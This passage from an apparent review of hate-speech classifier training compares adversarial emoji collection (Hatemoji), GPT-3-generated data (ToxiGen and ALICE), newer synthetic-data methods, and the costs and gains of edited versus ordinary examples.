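*Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) started with a classifier trained on the older datasets and all four text-only rounds. Ten annotators tried to fool it with entries that contained emoji. More than 60% of the first entries succeeded, about 35 percentage points more than in the last text-only round. The four rounds of adversarial training had not prepared the classifier for emoji, which annotators had rarely used until then.

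Once annotators targeted emoji, the classifier improved quickly. Three weekly rounds produced 5,912 entries, half of them edited versions with the opposite label. Training on about 2,000 entries from the first round raised the classifier's F1 score on emoji entries from 49.0 to 76.9, and later rounds did not raise it further. On a separate checklist for emoji-based hate, the classifier had caught 33% of hateful statements in which an emoji replaced the group's name. After the first round, it caught 83%.

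But some familiar errors remained. The classifier trained on one emoji round was right on only 45% of neutral statements without emoji, such as "My new manager is" followed by the name of a group, and on 43% after two rounds. This is the same "gay man" error, even though the training data included tens of thousands of entries written to expose such mistakes.

The classifier also did poorly on harmless sentences such as "I hate dogs" when symbols replaced some of the letters. After two emoji rounds, it classified 64% of them correctly, compared with 82% for Perspective. It may have learned to treat disguised spelling as a sign of hate, as BERT apparently did when trained on HateCheck. Kirk and colleagues point out that harmless text with disguised spelling is probably less common on social media than disguised slurs.

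### Sentences written by GPT-3

Language models can produce far more text than annotators. For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. For each group, about half of the prompts consisted of toxic sentences and half of harmless ones, and GPT-3 generated more of the same kind. Each group's name therefore appears about equally often with both labels. About 98% of the statements contain no profanity or slurs, so a classifier can't rely on those words either.

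The team generated 14,174 of the statements with a method called ALICE, which makes them harder to classify. As GPT-3 chooses each word, ALICE combines two scores:

score = 0.5 × log P(word, according to GPT-3) + 0.5 × log P(wrong label, according to a classifier)

The "wrong label" is "harmless" after a toxic prompt and "toxic" after a harmless one. GPT-3's score keeps the sentence fluent, while the classifier's score pushes it towards wording that the classifier will misclassify. In a comparison using 125 prompts, the classifier mislabelled 26.4% of the ALICE sentences and 16.8% of GPT-3's ordinary output.

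To test the data, the team fine-tuned HateBERT on equal numbers of ALICE and ordinary statements. On three datasets written by people, its AUC rose from 47–60% to 66–71%. A RoBERTa classifier improved less, from 49–65% to 54–70%. Both did far better on a human-checked part of ToxiGen, at 96% and 93%, which suggests that much of what they learned was specific to GPT-3's writing. The paper doesn't give error rates for each group, so these results don't show whether the classifiers flagged fewer harmless mentions of those groups.

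The training labels were also unreliable, because they were based on the kind of statement each prompt was meant to produce, not on what GPT-3 wrote. When people checked the output for the 125 prompts, they agreed with the "harmless" label more than 90% of the time, but with the "toxic" label for only 67.7% of the ordinary statements and 40.3% of the ALICE ones. Many harmless statements about minority groups are therefore labelled toxic, even though the labels look balanced. Training on them could teach a classifier to associate minority groups with toxicity, an association the dataset's makers wanted to remove.

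Length is another possible cue. Toxic statements about women average 81 characters and harmless ones 64. If lengths follow a bell curve, a rule that uses only length would be right about 59% of the time for this group. For statements about people with mental disabilities, the toxic ones are shorter, averaging 91 characters compared with 108 for harmless ones. Writing style may also reveal the label, because the harmless prompts drew on blogs and news articles, while the toxic ones drew on hate forums and Reddit. Hartvigsen and colleagues did not test whether the classifiers used either cue.

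### Synthetic data in 2025 and 2026

Recent projects try to make generated text more varied. *PersonaHate* uses personas because direct requests and fixed prompt templates often produce similar text. It reports that small classifiers trained on the resulting posts transfer well between datasets and perform nearly as well as commercial language models given only written instructions. This is useful for platforms that need a cheap classifier, although the classifiers may transfer well because the datasets share a cue.

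*ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026) trains a text generator by making it compete with another network. The paper describes two common failures of this approach. In mode collapse, the generator keeps producing a few similar texts, whose repeated phrases could become new surface cues. In semantic drift, texts lose the meaning their labels require. To limit both, the method uses neutral texts from a large language model as a reference point. It had the best average F1 of the methods tested on four hate-speech benchmarks.

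Language models can also write counterfactual pairs. *SALAD* (2025) identifies the parts of speech that most affect a model's accuracy, then asks a language model to reverse an example's label by changing words of those kinds. For natural language inference, it turns entailments into contradictions and vice versa but makes no neutral examples. Using a language model saves editors' time, but such restricted edits risk the problem that Joshi and He describe.

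Synthetic examples can also help models classify real text in a related task. In *Artificial Conversations, Real Results*, Mohammadi, Romano and colleagues (2025) trained language models to detect whether Italian job advertisements use inclusive language. In most cases, models trained on synthetic examples outperformed the others on both real and synthetic advertisements. Job advertisements are much more uniform than social media posts, so the benefit may be smaller for hate speech.

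None of these results rules out strong cues like those Proebsting and Poliak found in model-written text. A simple check would be to test how well a classifier predicts the labels of generated posts from their length, punctuation and most common phrases alone.

### The same number of examples, and what they cost

Adding any data can help, so edited or adversarial examples are worth the extra effort only if they help more than ordinary ones. Edited examples did so in the film-review study, but studies of natural language inference were less favourable. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that edited pairs improved performance on new kinds of text no more than a similar number of ordinary pairs did, and that they sometimes made a model less robust to challenging examples.

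Joshi and He found that edited pairs were more useful than ordinary ones in training sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples but less useful in larger sets, presumably because ordinary pairs covered more features. On MultiNLI, BERT did about equally well with either kind of data, while RoBERTa, which had more pre-training, scored 70.0% with edited pairs and 73.8% with ordinary ones. Current language models have had much more pre-training than RoBERTa and may gain even less from edited pairs, but these experiments predate them.

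Editing examples also takes time and money. Workers spent about five minutes editing each film review and four editing each inference example. Kaushik and colleagues paid $10,778 in total, or roughly 94 cents for each of the 11,500 or so edited examples they kept. For adversarial collection, Vidgen and colleagues paid annotators £16 an hour over four months, including training and meetings, and needed a system that returned the classifier's predictions immediately. Language models save most of the writing time, but the ToxiGen labels show that someone still has to check the output.

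No study here compares the same hate-speech classifier trained separately on equal numbers of edited, adversarial, synthetic and ordinary examples. The table instead shows each classifier's score on the kind of text its new training data targeted, alongside its score on a different test.

| New training data | Number of new examples | Score on targeted text | Score on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
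| Edited film reviews (BERT) | 1,707 | 95.1% accuracy on edited reviews | 82.9–89.4% accuracy on tweets and other reviews |
| Adversarial text, four rounds | 41,255 | F1 of 84.7 on entries from the same rounds | F1 of 49.0 on entries with emoji |
| Adversarial emoji, first round | About 2,000 | F1 of 76.9 on entries with emoji | 45% accuracy on neutral statements about groups |
| GPT-3 statements (HateBERT) | About 28,000 | 96% AUC on ToxiGen | 66–71% AUC on text written by people |

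The scores come from different measures and tests, so comparing them doesn't show which method works best. The emoji results are the most informative for hate speech, because the same classifier was evaluated on both tests. They also suggest that fixing a known gap can take few new examples. After training on 41,255 adversarial entries, the classifier still handled emoji poorly. Adding about 2,000 more entries produced most of the improvement, and its F1 score on text-only entries fell by only one point.
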